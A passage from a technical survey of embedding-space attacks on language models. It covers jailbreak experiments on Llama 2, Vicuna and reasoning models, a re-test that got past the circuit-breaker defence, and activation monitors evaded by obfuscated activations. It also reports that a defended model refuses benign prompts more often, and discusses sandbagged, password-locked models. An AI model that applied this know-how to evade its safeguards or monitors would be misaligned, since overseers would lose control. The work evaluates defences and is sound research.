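Jiang and Haghtalab tried their result on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They chose a text and searched for input vectors whose final-layer outputs decode to it. They started with a vector of zeros at the first position and took 200 gradient steps to bring the output at that position close to the target. They then fixed that vector and moved to the next position.

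They tested the search on 45 texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and the other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random words. The search succeeded on all 45. It took about ten seconds per token on one A100 processor, so the 37-word sentence took at least six minutes.

The search fitted one input vector for each output token, and GPT-2 never generated text from its own earlier output. The experiment therefore matches the theorem, but it is not an attack in which a few vectors produce a long answer. How much output a single soft token can control has to be measured separately. The search worked equally well on random strings, which no model could have memorised. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that producing a copyrighted sentence this way is weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

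### Existence, search and typed prompts

Gradient descent succeeded on GPT-2, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will work. Jiang and Haghtalab note that finding the input may be intractable in the worst case, but that this offers little protection because attackers need only some successes and jailbreaks are common in practice. This is a fair point, but the evidence for it comes from attack experiments, not the theorem. The radius in the proof is also of little help to a tester, because it depends on the largest output each layer could give for any normalised input, which may be far larger than any output seen in a real search.

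The attacker also has to know the output in advance, and someone who can already write a dangerous recipe gains little by making a model repeat it. Jiang and Haghtalab answer that an attacker can force a known opening and let the model supply the rest. The usual target response works this way, but surjectivity covers only forcing the opening, and only partly, because an opening of several tokens requires generation.

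They take the theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough and that developers also need to filter the output. The theorem rules out any training method that would make harmful output vectors unreachable from every input vector. But it leaves open whether training can protect a model against everything a user could type, because there are finitely many typed prompts up to a given length, and they can reach only a vanishingly small part of the output space.

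*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different text prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. A function with this property, where no two inputs share an output, is called injective. This does not conflict with the three solutions in the tanh example, because the injectivity result applies only to strings of tokens, while the surjectivity result applies to arbitrary input vectors.

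### What a few added vectors can do

The usual continuous attack keeps the request and adds a few free vectors, as in prompt tuning. Theorists who study prompt tuning ask whether one set of vectors can make a frozen model perform a task correctly on all inputs. Surjectivity requires less in this respect, because each output can have a different input. The difference is similar to the one between individual and universal attacks.

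Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a strict limit for a model whose weights are already fixed. They studied prefix-tuning, which places free vectors in front of the request in every layer and is therefore at least as powerful as a soft prompt at the input. With a single prefix vector s, the output of an attention layer at position i changes from t_i to

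t_i′ = a_i · W_V s + (1 − a_i) · t_i

where a_i is the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix and W_V is a fixed matrix. Suppose a word gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its attention to three words of the request. If the prefix takes half of the attention, those shares fall to 30, 15 and 5 per cent, but their ratios stay the same. The prefix can therefore push the output in a fixed direction but can't change which words of the request matter most to each other in that layer.

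Their experiments used small transformers that sort digits. A model trained to sort in ascending order got 91 per cent of sequences right. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent accuracy, while using a prefix instead gave 0 per cent. Another model was trained on four tasks and chose among them at random. Adding a prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task from about 25 per cent to between 90 and 98 per cent. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy, but a prefix for a counting task that needed a new skill reached only 1 per cent.

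All of this is consistent with surjectivity, because a prefix might well make the ascending sorter print one particular descending list even though no prefix makes it sort every list that way. The result is also less of an obstacle to an attacker than it seems, because a chat model has usually learned the harmful skill in pretraining and the attack only has to select it.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which training task the model faces. From this they derive a similar division between tasks for which some prompt is optimal and tasks that require changing the model's weights.

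Petrov and colleagues note that the attention limit doesn't hold for soft prompts placed after the request, where Schwinn and colleagues put their attacked vectors. Vectors in that position can take in information from the request. A prefix can also alter attention in later layers by changing their inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports large changes in the attention patterns of real language models and argues that some other weakness explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly. The single-layer formula can still be correct, but it doesn't reliably predict what a deep model will resist.

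### Universality when the weights are chosen

In the same 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues design a transformer in which one soft token can produce any of the V^N possible answers of N tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. A single text token could select at most V answers. Unlike the surjectivity theorem, this result covers ordinary token-by-token generation. But the network just reads the answer off the soft token, one entry at a time, which is not how trained models work. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, for example, the soft token for the answer 3, 7, 1 is the vector (0.2, 0.6, 0).

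*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang et al., 2023) likewise shows that a specially built transformer can approximate any reasonably smooth function from sequences to sequences, given the right prompt. The network in effect stores all the possible functions, rounded to a chosen precision, and the prompt selects one. For a one-layer transformer with fixed weights, however, the paper constructs two examples that share a token and proves that no soft prompt can make the network give the right output for both.

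The construction in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) does not require such a store. Each prefix vector contains a location and the value the target function should have there. For a given input, the attention layer averages these values, giving the most weight to those whose locations are nearest the input. With enough prefix vectors, one attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, and T + 2 layers suffice for functions on sequences of length T.

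The prefix may need to be extremely long. Petrov and colleagues' bound on its length grows as ε^(−10−14m−4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. For m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 10^114. Halving the error by training the weights instead would typically take 2^8, or 256, times as many parameters. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be much too pessimistic. Their construction also needs vectors with larger norms for functions that change more abruptly, which they suggest may explain why optimised prefixes tend to have larger norms than token embeddings.

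They suggest that the result may extend to text, since a long enough string of tokens can encode a soft token, and they ask whether it is possible to prevent a transformer from misbehaving. They also say that the weights they assume are highly unlikely to occur in a model trained on real data. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, weaken that assumption considerably. They prove that one softmax attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given a suitable soft prompt. The result involves a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

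Hsu and Lai's result and the surjectivity theorem both show that freely chosen vectors can control a transformer's output even if it has learned no skills from training, but they rest on quite different assumptions. The surjectivity theorem holds for deep networks with any weights, but the attacker must set the vector at every position. The universality proofs let the attacker add vectors without changing the request, but they apply only to a constructed network or a single random layer. Neither kind of proof covers a trained chat model that receives twenty soft tokens and then writes its own answer.

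## Attack experiments on safety-tuned models

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues ran the first experiment to test whether a few free vectors can make a trained chat model give harmful answers. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat on a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled. The attack needed only a few steps per request, and the model produced the target opening every time.

This score covers only the opening of each answer, and a model that starts by agreeing to help may still refuse, change the subject or write nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues saw some answers get stuck repeating one harmful phrase. They expected a small change to fix this, such as penalizing the answer's perplexity in the attack's loss. That penalty may not work, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

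### The 2024 study

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues ran a larger test that also examined the models' answers. They used 520 requests from the same set and four models with about 7 billion weights each, and generated a 100-token answer at every tenth step of the 200-step attack. The attack counted as successful if a program found no phrases typical of refusals, such as "Sorry", in the answer.

Of the four models, only Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, were chat models whose refusals an attack could remove. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a pretrained model without safety tuning, and LlamaGuard is a classifier that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The success rates on these two models were all above 93 per cent, but they are weak evidence about refusal.

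The study has three measures of success:

- The first affirmative response rate is for individual attacks. The program checks only the answer from the first step at which the target opening appears.
- The last attack rate is for universal attacks. The program checks only the answers that the final vectors produce.
- The cumulative success rate is for both. A request counts as a success if any answer from the whole optimisation passes the check.

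The table gives these rates for the two chat models, in per cent, on the same requests that the attack used for its optimisation.

| Model | Attack | Measure | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Individual | First response | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 | Individual | Cumulative | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | Universal | Last attack | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
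| Llama 2 | Universal | Cumulative | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Vicuna | Individual | First response | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna | Individual | Cumulative | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Vicuna | Universal | Last attack | 85.4 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| Vicuna | Universal | Cumulative | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 |

The best individual attacks had a cumulative success rate of 100 per cent on every model except Vicuna, where the best was 99.4 per cent.

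The cumulative rate is higher partly because the attacker gets about twenty tries at each request. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be 1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8 per cent. Someone attacking a downloaded model does get these tries, so the measure suits that threat. But scoring errors add up in the same way. If the scoring program wrongly passed 5 per cent of useless answers, a model that never gave a useful one would still have a cumulative rate of 1 − 0.95^20 = 64 per cent.

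The first response rate on Llama 2 was 68.5 per cent at best, even though the 2023 attack had made the same model write the agreeing opening every time. The two attacks differ in detail, but the gap suggests that Llama 2 often wrote the opening and then refused, or at least used a phrase that the program counted as a refusal.

The table also shows that the individual attack's search missed vectors that work. With one vector on Llama 2, the universal attack had a cumulative rate of 99.6 per cent, while the individual attack had only 89.4 per cent. The individual attack should do at least as well, because an attacker working on a single request could use any vector that the universal attack finds. If the scores are right, nearly all of the individual attack's failures came from the optimiser rather than from the model's robustness.

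### Requests the attack had not seen

Schwinn and colleagues also optimised universal attacks on 130 of the requests and tested them on the other 390. On Llama 2, the cumulative success rate was between 98.5 and 100 per cent. The final vectors had lower success rates of 89.7 per cent for one vector, 89.0 for five and 66.9 for twenty. On Vicuna, the final vectors succeeded on about 85 per cent of the unseen requests, regardless of the number of vectors.

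Schwinn and colleagues found that vectors from earlier in the optimisation worked better than the final ones, which suggests that the attack had begun to overfit. An attacker would therefore benefit from saving vectors at several points in the optimisation and choosing between them on a few held-out requests.

These figures are harder to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the model generated its 100 tokens after the request, the attacked vectors and the target opening. If the researchers supplied the opening themselves, it may have contributed to the results, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues. This makes no difference where the vectors would have made the model write the opening anyway, but the paper doesn't report how often that would have happened for unseen requests, and it doesn't compare the results with those from the opening alone.

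The keyword check may also have capped the scores. Schwinn and colleagues list twelve requests on which most attacks against Mistral failed. All twelve contain the word "illegal" or "legally", and an answer that repeats the request will contain it too. If the program treats such a word as a sign of refusal, it will reject the answer regardless of the rest. Twelve of the 520 requests are 2.3 per cent, and the universal attacks on Mistral scored 97.7 per cent with one, five and twenty vectors. These failures look more like scoring errors than refusals, especially in a model without safety tuning.

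### Fine-tuning, toxicity and perplexity

Someone who has the weights could also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations, and it then answered 88.8 per cent of the 390 unseen requests. The universal attack reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6 per cent after 90. It also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers, only target openings.

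The attack clearly takes little compute, but this doesn't show that it is better than fine-tuning. The study reports only one fine-tuning setup, and an iteration of each method may not require the same compute.

Schwinn and colleagues also scored the answers with toxic-bert, a model that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. The attack raised the scores significantly on Llama 2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, but not on Vicuna (p = 0.73). Llama 2 gave more toxic answers when attacked than when fine-tuned. In a universal attack on Llama 2, attack vectors with a lower loss produced more toxic answers, so making the target opening more likely seems to push the model towards harmful text.

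But toxic-bert mainly detects explicit language. It could give politely worded burglary instructions a score near zero, and it would give a string of insults a high score even though they contain no instructions anyone could use.

The attacked models' answers had lower perplexity than their normal ones, so the attack didn't reduce the text to gibberish. But the repetitive answers from 2023 would probably have low perplexity too. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and they left open whether the attack leads models to make up more information. In one of their examples, the attacked model answers a question about killing a neighbour with a guide to committing fraud.

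The 2024 study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that changing the input vectors, but not the weights, was enough to get two small chat models to answer nearly all of a standard set of requests. Many of those answers might still have been useless to a criminal.

### Newer open models

Later researchers have used stricter scoring and newer models, though most of the models are still small. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 open models from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Phi, some with added defences. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. When asked directly, most models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 300 harmful requests. The embedding attack often raised this rate greatly and took about five seconds per request on an H100 processor.

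This makes it unlikely that the high success rates of 2024 came only from the keyword check. But Beyer and colleagues also supplied the target opening without attacking any vectors, and this, too, often had a far higher success rate than asking directly, so the comparison missing from the 2024 study matters.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested a weaker attack, which limits how far the request's embeddings may move and takes at most ten steps. They used HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Increasing the number of steps from one to ten raised the share of requests on which the attack succeeded from 18.6 to 49.3 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 24.5 to 72.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 12.6 to 35.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model.

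Qwen3's lower attack success rate may mean that it is more robust, but a distance limit is hard to compare between models with different embeddings. The search was also far from finished, since increasing the number of steps from five to ten on Qwen2.5 raised the success rate from 59.9 to 72.1 per cent. An attack with more steps and no distance limit would probably succeed more often on all three models.

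In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of tampering with open-weight models, including an embedding attack, on 21 models that included versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than 10 per cent. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. On every model, the most harmful of the nine attacks scored above 0.74. That attack was typically a form of fine-tuning, so these scores don't show how well the embedding attack works on its own.

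### When random noise does better

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested the optimised attack on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. It compared the attack with a much cruder one that adds random noise to the request's embeddings and uses no gradients.

The researchers ran each attack 20 times on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer that it labelled unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests broken, meaning that at least one of the 20 runs gave an unsafe answer.

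| Model | No attack | Optimised vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |

Noise also succeeded on the remaining seven requests on Qwen2.5, after up to 160 runs. Dubey and colleagues therefore report a 100 per cent success rate for noise on all six models, but with equal numbers of runs the optimised attack did slightly better on Qwen2.5.

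SmolLM3 and Mistral answer almost any request without an attack, so testing them shows little about how easily refusal breaks. On Mistral, the optimised vectors lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 99 per cent without an attack to 70 per cent, so they were either damaging the answers or badly tuned for that model. The 58 per cent on Llama 3.1 is therefore probably an underestimate of what optimised vectors can do.

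The comparison also favours noise because each run draws a new sample, while the optimised attack uses the same vectors in all 20 runs. A fairer comparison would use the cumulative measure from 2024, which takes answers from many points in the optimisation.

The noise was often large, with an average length ranging from 6 per cent of the embeddings' length in SmolLM3 to 240 per cent in Mistral. Dubey and colleagues find it remarkable that the models could still follow the requests. This is less surprising given that Jia and colleagues found that random noise hides the original token only when it is much longer than the embedding. In the models that normally refuse, noise seems to disrupt refusal well before it makes the request unrecognisable.

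A tester who ran only the optimised attack on Llama 3.1 would have concluded that the model withstood 42 of the 100 requests, but random sampling breaks all of them in an average of 1.8 runs. Some of the difference comes from fairly mild requests. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only noise succeeded, and five of these were requests for personal medical treatment plans.

### Reasoning models

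A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an attacker can't simply aim for an output that opens by agreeing to the request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) got round this in OpenAI's tests of its own o1 models. They sampled the model's reasoning on a set of training problems, then optimised soft tokens to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, as likely as possible.

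Zaremba and colleagues tested the attack on mathematical problems rather than harmful requests. They put the soft tokens in a part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore, and optimised them to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. They then tested the same soft tokens on problems that they had not used in the optimisation. These answers are much easier to score than harmful ones, since anyone can check whether the model answered 42.

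The success rate quickly came close to 100 per cent as the number of unrestricted soft tokens increased. Their vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, so this attack exploited the lack of constraints far more than the 2024 attack did.

More reasoning time still helped the models on nearly all the tasks. Zaremba and colleagues also tried capping the length of each soft token at the average for ordinary embeddings. With enough capped tokens, the attack still worked quite well at the amounts of reasoning they tested. They are less sure of this result, because the cap made the optimisation harder and a better search might have found a stronger attack.

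Open-weight reasoning models may benefit less from extra reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that longer reasoning made open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust if the reasoning was hidden from the attacker, but consistently less robust if the attacker had access to it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, and the attack by Zaremba and colleagues depends on it because its target includes the reasoning.

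*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) also uses a continuous attack on an open reasoning model, but with a different goal. It optimises an input embedding that can be placed before any problem to keep the model reasoning without end. On a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, the attack made the output reach its maximum length in every case. An attacker can evidently use input vectors to control such a model's reasoning, but this attack doesn't produce a harmful answer, since the model never finishes reasoning.

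No published study appears to have tested whether optimised embeddings remove refusal in gpt-oss, Llama 4, Gemma 3 or the full-size DeepSeek models. The evidence that these attacks work comes mainly from chat models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. Attacking larger open models would take more memory, and attacking those that reason would also require a target output that accounts for the reasoning.

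## The re-test of the circuit breaker defence

Ordinary safety tuning gave the models in these experiments little protection. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to do far better. An embedding attack on two defended models succeeded on fewer than one request in six. In July 2024, a month after the paper came out, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler used a modified version of the attack on the same two models and got a harmful answer to every request.

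### How circuit breaking works

Safety tuning mostly affects how an answer begins, while circuit breaking targets the rest. Circuit breaking changes the model's hidden activations during harmful output so that they no longer hold the information needed to continue, and the answer breaks down into nonsense.

Training uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers. Llama 3 would normally refuse such requests, so to make it represent the harmful answers they removed the requests and kept only the answers. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals. Each set has its own loss:

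L_s = max( 0, cos( h_orig(x_s), h_cb(x_s) ) )

L_r = || h_orig(x_r) − h_cb(x_r) ||_2

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

Here h_orig(x) is the activation of the original model on text x, and h_cb(x) is the activation of the model being trained. The text x_s comes from the circuit breaker set and x_r from the retain set, t is the training step, which runs up to T, and α is a constant.

The rerouting loss L_s is 1 when the original and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activation was (3, 4), the new model can bring this loss to zero by producing (4, −3). The retain loss L_r penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text. Training starts with nearly all the weight on rerouting and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

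Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100 processor. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral-7B and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3-8B.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that the method works regardless of the attack, because a model that writes a harmful answer must represent it internally, whatever prompt led to it. But the losses are computed only on activations that the training texts produce. If some input leads to a harmful answer through activations that differ enough from those, the training gives no reason to expect rerouting. Experiments are needed to find out whether such inputs exist and how hard they are to find.

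### The original embedding attack

Zou and colleagues tested their models with nine attacks on requests from HarmBench. One was the usual embedding attack, which adds free vectors to the request and optimises them to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. HarmBench's classifier scored the answers, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. The defence cut the embedding attack's success rate from 92.1 to 15.7 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 80.4 to 9.6 per cent on Llama-3-8B. A third model, Cygnet, combined circuit breaking with related methods. The embedding attack succeeded on 7.9 per cent of requests to Cygnet, and the other attacks failed on every request.

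The paper calls the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs", yet it also presents attacks of this kind as a proxy for the worst an attacker could do. They are a good proxy only if the search is strong, and the paper's own results gave some reason to doubt that it was. On the defended Mistral, a text attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time. The embedding attack succeeded less often, even though every typed prompt is also a sequence of embeddings.

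The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR can reword the request while the embedding attack only adds vectors to it. Still, the result resembles the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues take as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

### What each change exposed

Schwinn and Geisler kept the models and the general method, changed the attack's optimiser and starting point, and judged more answers per request. They did no further tuning. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

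| Attack | Answers judged per request | Defended Mistral-7B | Defended Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 1 | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The optimiser turns each gradient into a step, and a poor one can stall even when vectors that work are within reach. A gradient search also explores only the region around its starting point. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking, and a different starting point or optimiser can sometimes overcome it. The re-test doesn't establish whether circuit breaking masks gradients, but it does show that much of the original result came from a search that missed vectors that work. The re-test changed the optimiser and the starting point together, so the figures don't show how much each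 contributed.

The third change exposed a problem with judging a single answer. The attack's loss measures only how likely the agreeing opening is, while circuit breaking is designed to act after the opening. Zou and colleagues describe answers that begin harmfully and then turn into meaningless text. The loss can therefore keep falling while the answers become no more harmful, or even become worse for the attacker, so the last vectors may not be the most effective. By taking an answer every five steps, Schwinn and Geisler also found successes that occurred before the final step.

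The middle row is the fair comparison with the original figures because it counts success in the same way. It is about 42 percentage points higher for both models. The last row also changes the measure, allowing twenty answers per request. It would help to know how the original attack scores on that measure, since some of the remaining increase might appear with that attack too.

### Judge errors

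With twenty answers, the judge has twenty chances to label a useless one harmful, and these errors accumulate as they did in the cumulative rates of the earlier study. Schwinn and Geisler checked 40 judgements by hand and found that one of the 20 answers labelled harmful was not harmful, while three of the 20 labelled harmless were.

The first of these numbers means that about 5 per cent of the answers the judge called harmful were harmless, which is different from the share of all harmless answers that it mislabels. With a sample of 20, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent. If every request had only one answer that the judge called harmful, the real success rate would be around 95 per cent, or 75 per cent if the judge's error share is 25 per cent. It should be higher in practice, because a request with several such answers counts as a false success only if the judge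 was wrong about all of them.

Errors of this size can't explain the rise in the middle row. If the error rates from the hand check also hold for single answers, the corrected success rates are about 61 per cent for Mistral and 56 per cent for Llama 3. These are slightly higher than the reported rates because the judge labelled more harmful answers as harmless than the reverse. The finding that the original test greatly overstated the defence is therefore secure, though the exact figure of 100 per cent is less certain.

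A judge can also correctly identify harmful intent in an answer that would be of little use to anyone. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that the defended Llama 3 often starts to stutter late in its answers. An answer with a harmful first paragraph and a garbled second one may count as a successful attack even though the instructions are incomplete.

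### One harmful answer in twenty

A success rate of 100 per cent here means that, for every request, the judge accepted at least one of twenty answers. It doesn't mean that an attacker can expect a harmful answer on each attempt. Zou and colleagues describe their target as content that a model should *never* produce. The standard is fair for testing a claim that the model can't produce such content, because one real example would refute it.

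In embedding space, the defence seems to have made attacks only slightly harder. When the judge saw one answer per request, the improved attack on the defended models still succeeded 35 and 29 percentage points less often than the original attack on the undefended ones. But if all requests were equally hard and each attempt independent, an attacker would need only 1.7 to 1.9 answers on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 without the defence. Real requests vary in difficulty, but none needed more than the twenty answers, which take about 100 optimisation steps at one answer every five steps.

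The attacker then has to pick the useful answer out of the twenty. This is easy for a threatening letter, but much harder for a chemical procedure if the attacker doesn't know enough chemistry to spot a wrong one.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a July 2024 post by the research group Confirm Labs, led to an argument about the same question. The group had attacked the defended Llama 3 with optimised text on a single request, and the attack worked with the fourth target opening they tried. A reader objected that one tuned example shows little, and that the defence has done well if an attacker needs four times as many runs and still breaks the model only some of the time. Confirm Labs replied that a working opening had been very easy to find. Another commenter argued that a single case is informative about a method that is claimed to be robust.

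The reader and the other commenter are both right, but about different claims. The reader's measure matters to a company that wants attacks to take a lot of effort, while the commenter's argument applies to a claim that the model is safe against all attacks.

The same post also found that the defended model refused 38.5 per cent of a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound harmful, while the original Llama 3 refused 4 per cent. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise in refusals, from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent, on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. A model that refuses more suspicious requests will also resist more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the model being stricter about which requests it accepts.

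### Caveats and the missing reply

Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that their threat model is unrealistic for closed models. It is realistic for the two models in the test, which anyone can download, but a criminal would have no reason to attack these defended versions because the original Llama 3 and Mistral are just as easy to download. The re-test is therefore mainly useful for measuring how well the method works, for developers who might use it in a model with no undefended copy in circulation.

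They also note that they suspected the first result because, in other domains, an attack without limits is expected to succeed every time. No proof shows that the same must hold for a trained chat model with a few added vectors. The expectation was a good reason to test again, and the second experiment measured higher success rates.

Zou and colleagues, who developed the defence, don't appear to have published a reply. They presented their work at NeurIPS on 13 December 2024, five months after the re-test. In the proceedings, they still report 15.7 and 9.6 per cent for the embedding attack, and they don't mention the new result in the limitations section or the references.

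### Later tests of circuit breakers

A separate group confirmed that embedding attacks work. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports a 95 per cent success rate on harmful test requests with one universal set of vectors. It suggests that the vectors keep the activations from looking harmful, so the rerouting doesn't start.

Geisler and colleagues showed that the choice of target also matters for text attacks. Their attack updates its target at each step rather than aiming for one fixed opening. It samples answers from the attacked model, has a judge score them, and changes the prompt to raise the probability of the more harmful answers and lower that of the rest. On 200 HarmBench requests, this raised the success rate against the defended Llama 3 from 2 to 23 per cent.

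They also report 50 per cent, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent. It covers only requests on which they had already broken the undefended model, and they used that model's harmful answers to guide the search. Simon Geisler worked on both this study and the 2024 re-test, so the two are not fully independent.

This experiment also provides the best evidence that circuit breaking still gives some protection. The improved text attack succeeded on 73 per cent of requests against the undefended Llama 3, so the defence prevented about two thirds of its successes. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) found a similar pattern with attacks that exploit a chat service's option to force answers into a fixed format. The defence made these attacks less successful on their own, but it did not withstand one of them combined with an attack on the wording of the prompt.

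Rerouting seems to work best against activation edits that stay the same for every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this on models that answer well only when the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit recovered 99 per cent of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model, but none after circuit breaking. The password still worked, and removing the matrices added by circuit breaking undid the effect, so the ability remained in the model. The model applies the rerouting every time it runs, which defeats a fixed edit. An attacker who optimises new vectors for each request can adapt to it, so the paper limits its claim to fixed edits.

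O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge about dangerous biology in models with 6.9 billion weights. Circuit breaking withstood attacks on the activations about as well as removing the relevant texts before pretraining did, but it soon failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless text. Unlike removing the texts, it helped stop the model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, though no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt.

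Most re-tests use the weights that Zou and colleagues released, which may not be typical of the method, so the results may not hold for other models trained with it. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released Llama 3 model scores 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the undefended model, which is unusual for a defence. A version that the *AnchorRep* researchers trained from the published recipe scored 0.18 points lower. They didn't look for the cause. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers, so the gap doesn't show that the two versions differ in robustness.

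Beyer and colleagues also trained their own versions of Llama 3, for between 1 and 300 steps. The versions that did better against embedding attacks generally also did better against a set of six text attacks. The embedding attack can therefore still be useful for choosing between versions of a defence, even if a stronger search would eventually break them all.

### Monitors and other defences on activations

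Zou and colleagues also tried replacing rerouting with a monitor, a small classifier that checks the activations for each token of the answer and stops the model if they look harmful. The better of two such classifiers held the embedding attack's success rate to 13.0 per cent on Mistral and 12.2 per cent on Llama 3, close to the original results for rerouting. But as they point out, the attacker in this test didn't know about the classifier and didn't try to fool it.

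*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examines a later defence based on activations. It argues that researchers should now test every such defence with attacks designed for it, citing the 100 per cent result as one reason. It also argues that reading thousands of numbers at once does not make a monitor safe, since attackers have already got past monitors that do this.

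## Training models against small continuous attacks

Circuit breaking trains a model on a fixed set of texts, while adversarial training attacks the model as it learns and trains it to refuse anyway. Each update changes the model, so the trainer has to compute a new attack at every step. To keep the computation manageable, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* used small changes to the embeddings as the attacks. The trained models resisted most text attacks much better than before, but a continuous attack with no limit on how far it could move the embeddings still broke all of them.

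### The min-max problem

For an image classifier, adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ T(x): L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is an input with correct label y, T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change.

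If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, no permitted change to the training inputs would produce a higher loss than the one found. In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum with a few gradient steps, so a worse permitted change may exist. The problem excludes changes outside T(x).

An attacker who wants an image classifier to fail often needs only some wrong label. Against a language model, the attacker wants a particular harmful answer ŷ, so the inner problem becomes

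δ* = the δ in T(x) that maximises log p_θ( ŷ | x + δ )

R2D2, an earlier method, computes this attack in text using GCG, Zou and colleagues' gradient-guided suffix search. The new method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), instead moves the embedding of each token in the request by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm.

### One training step

CAT trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A step goes as follows:

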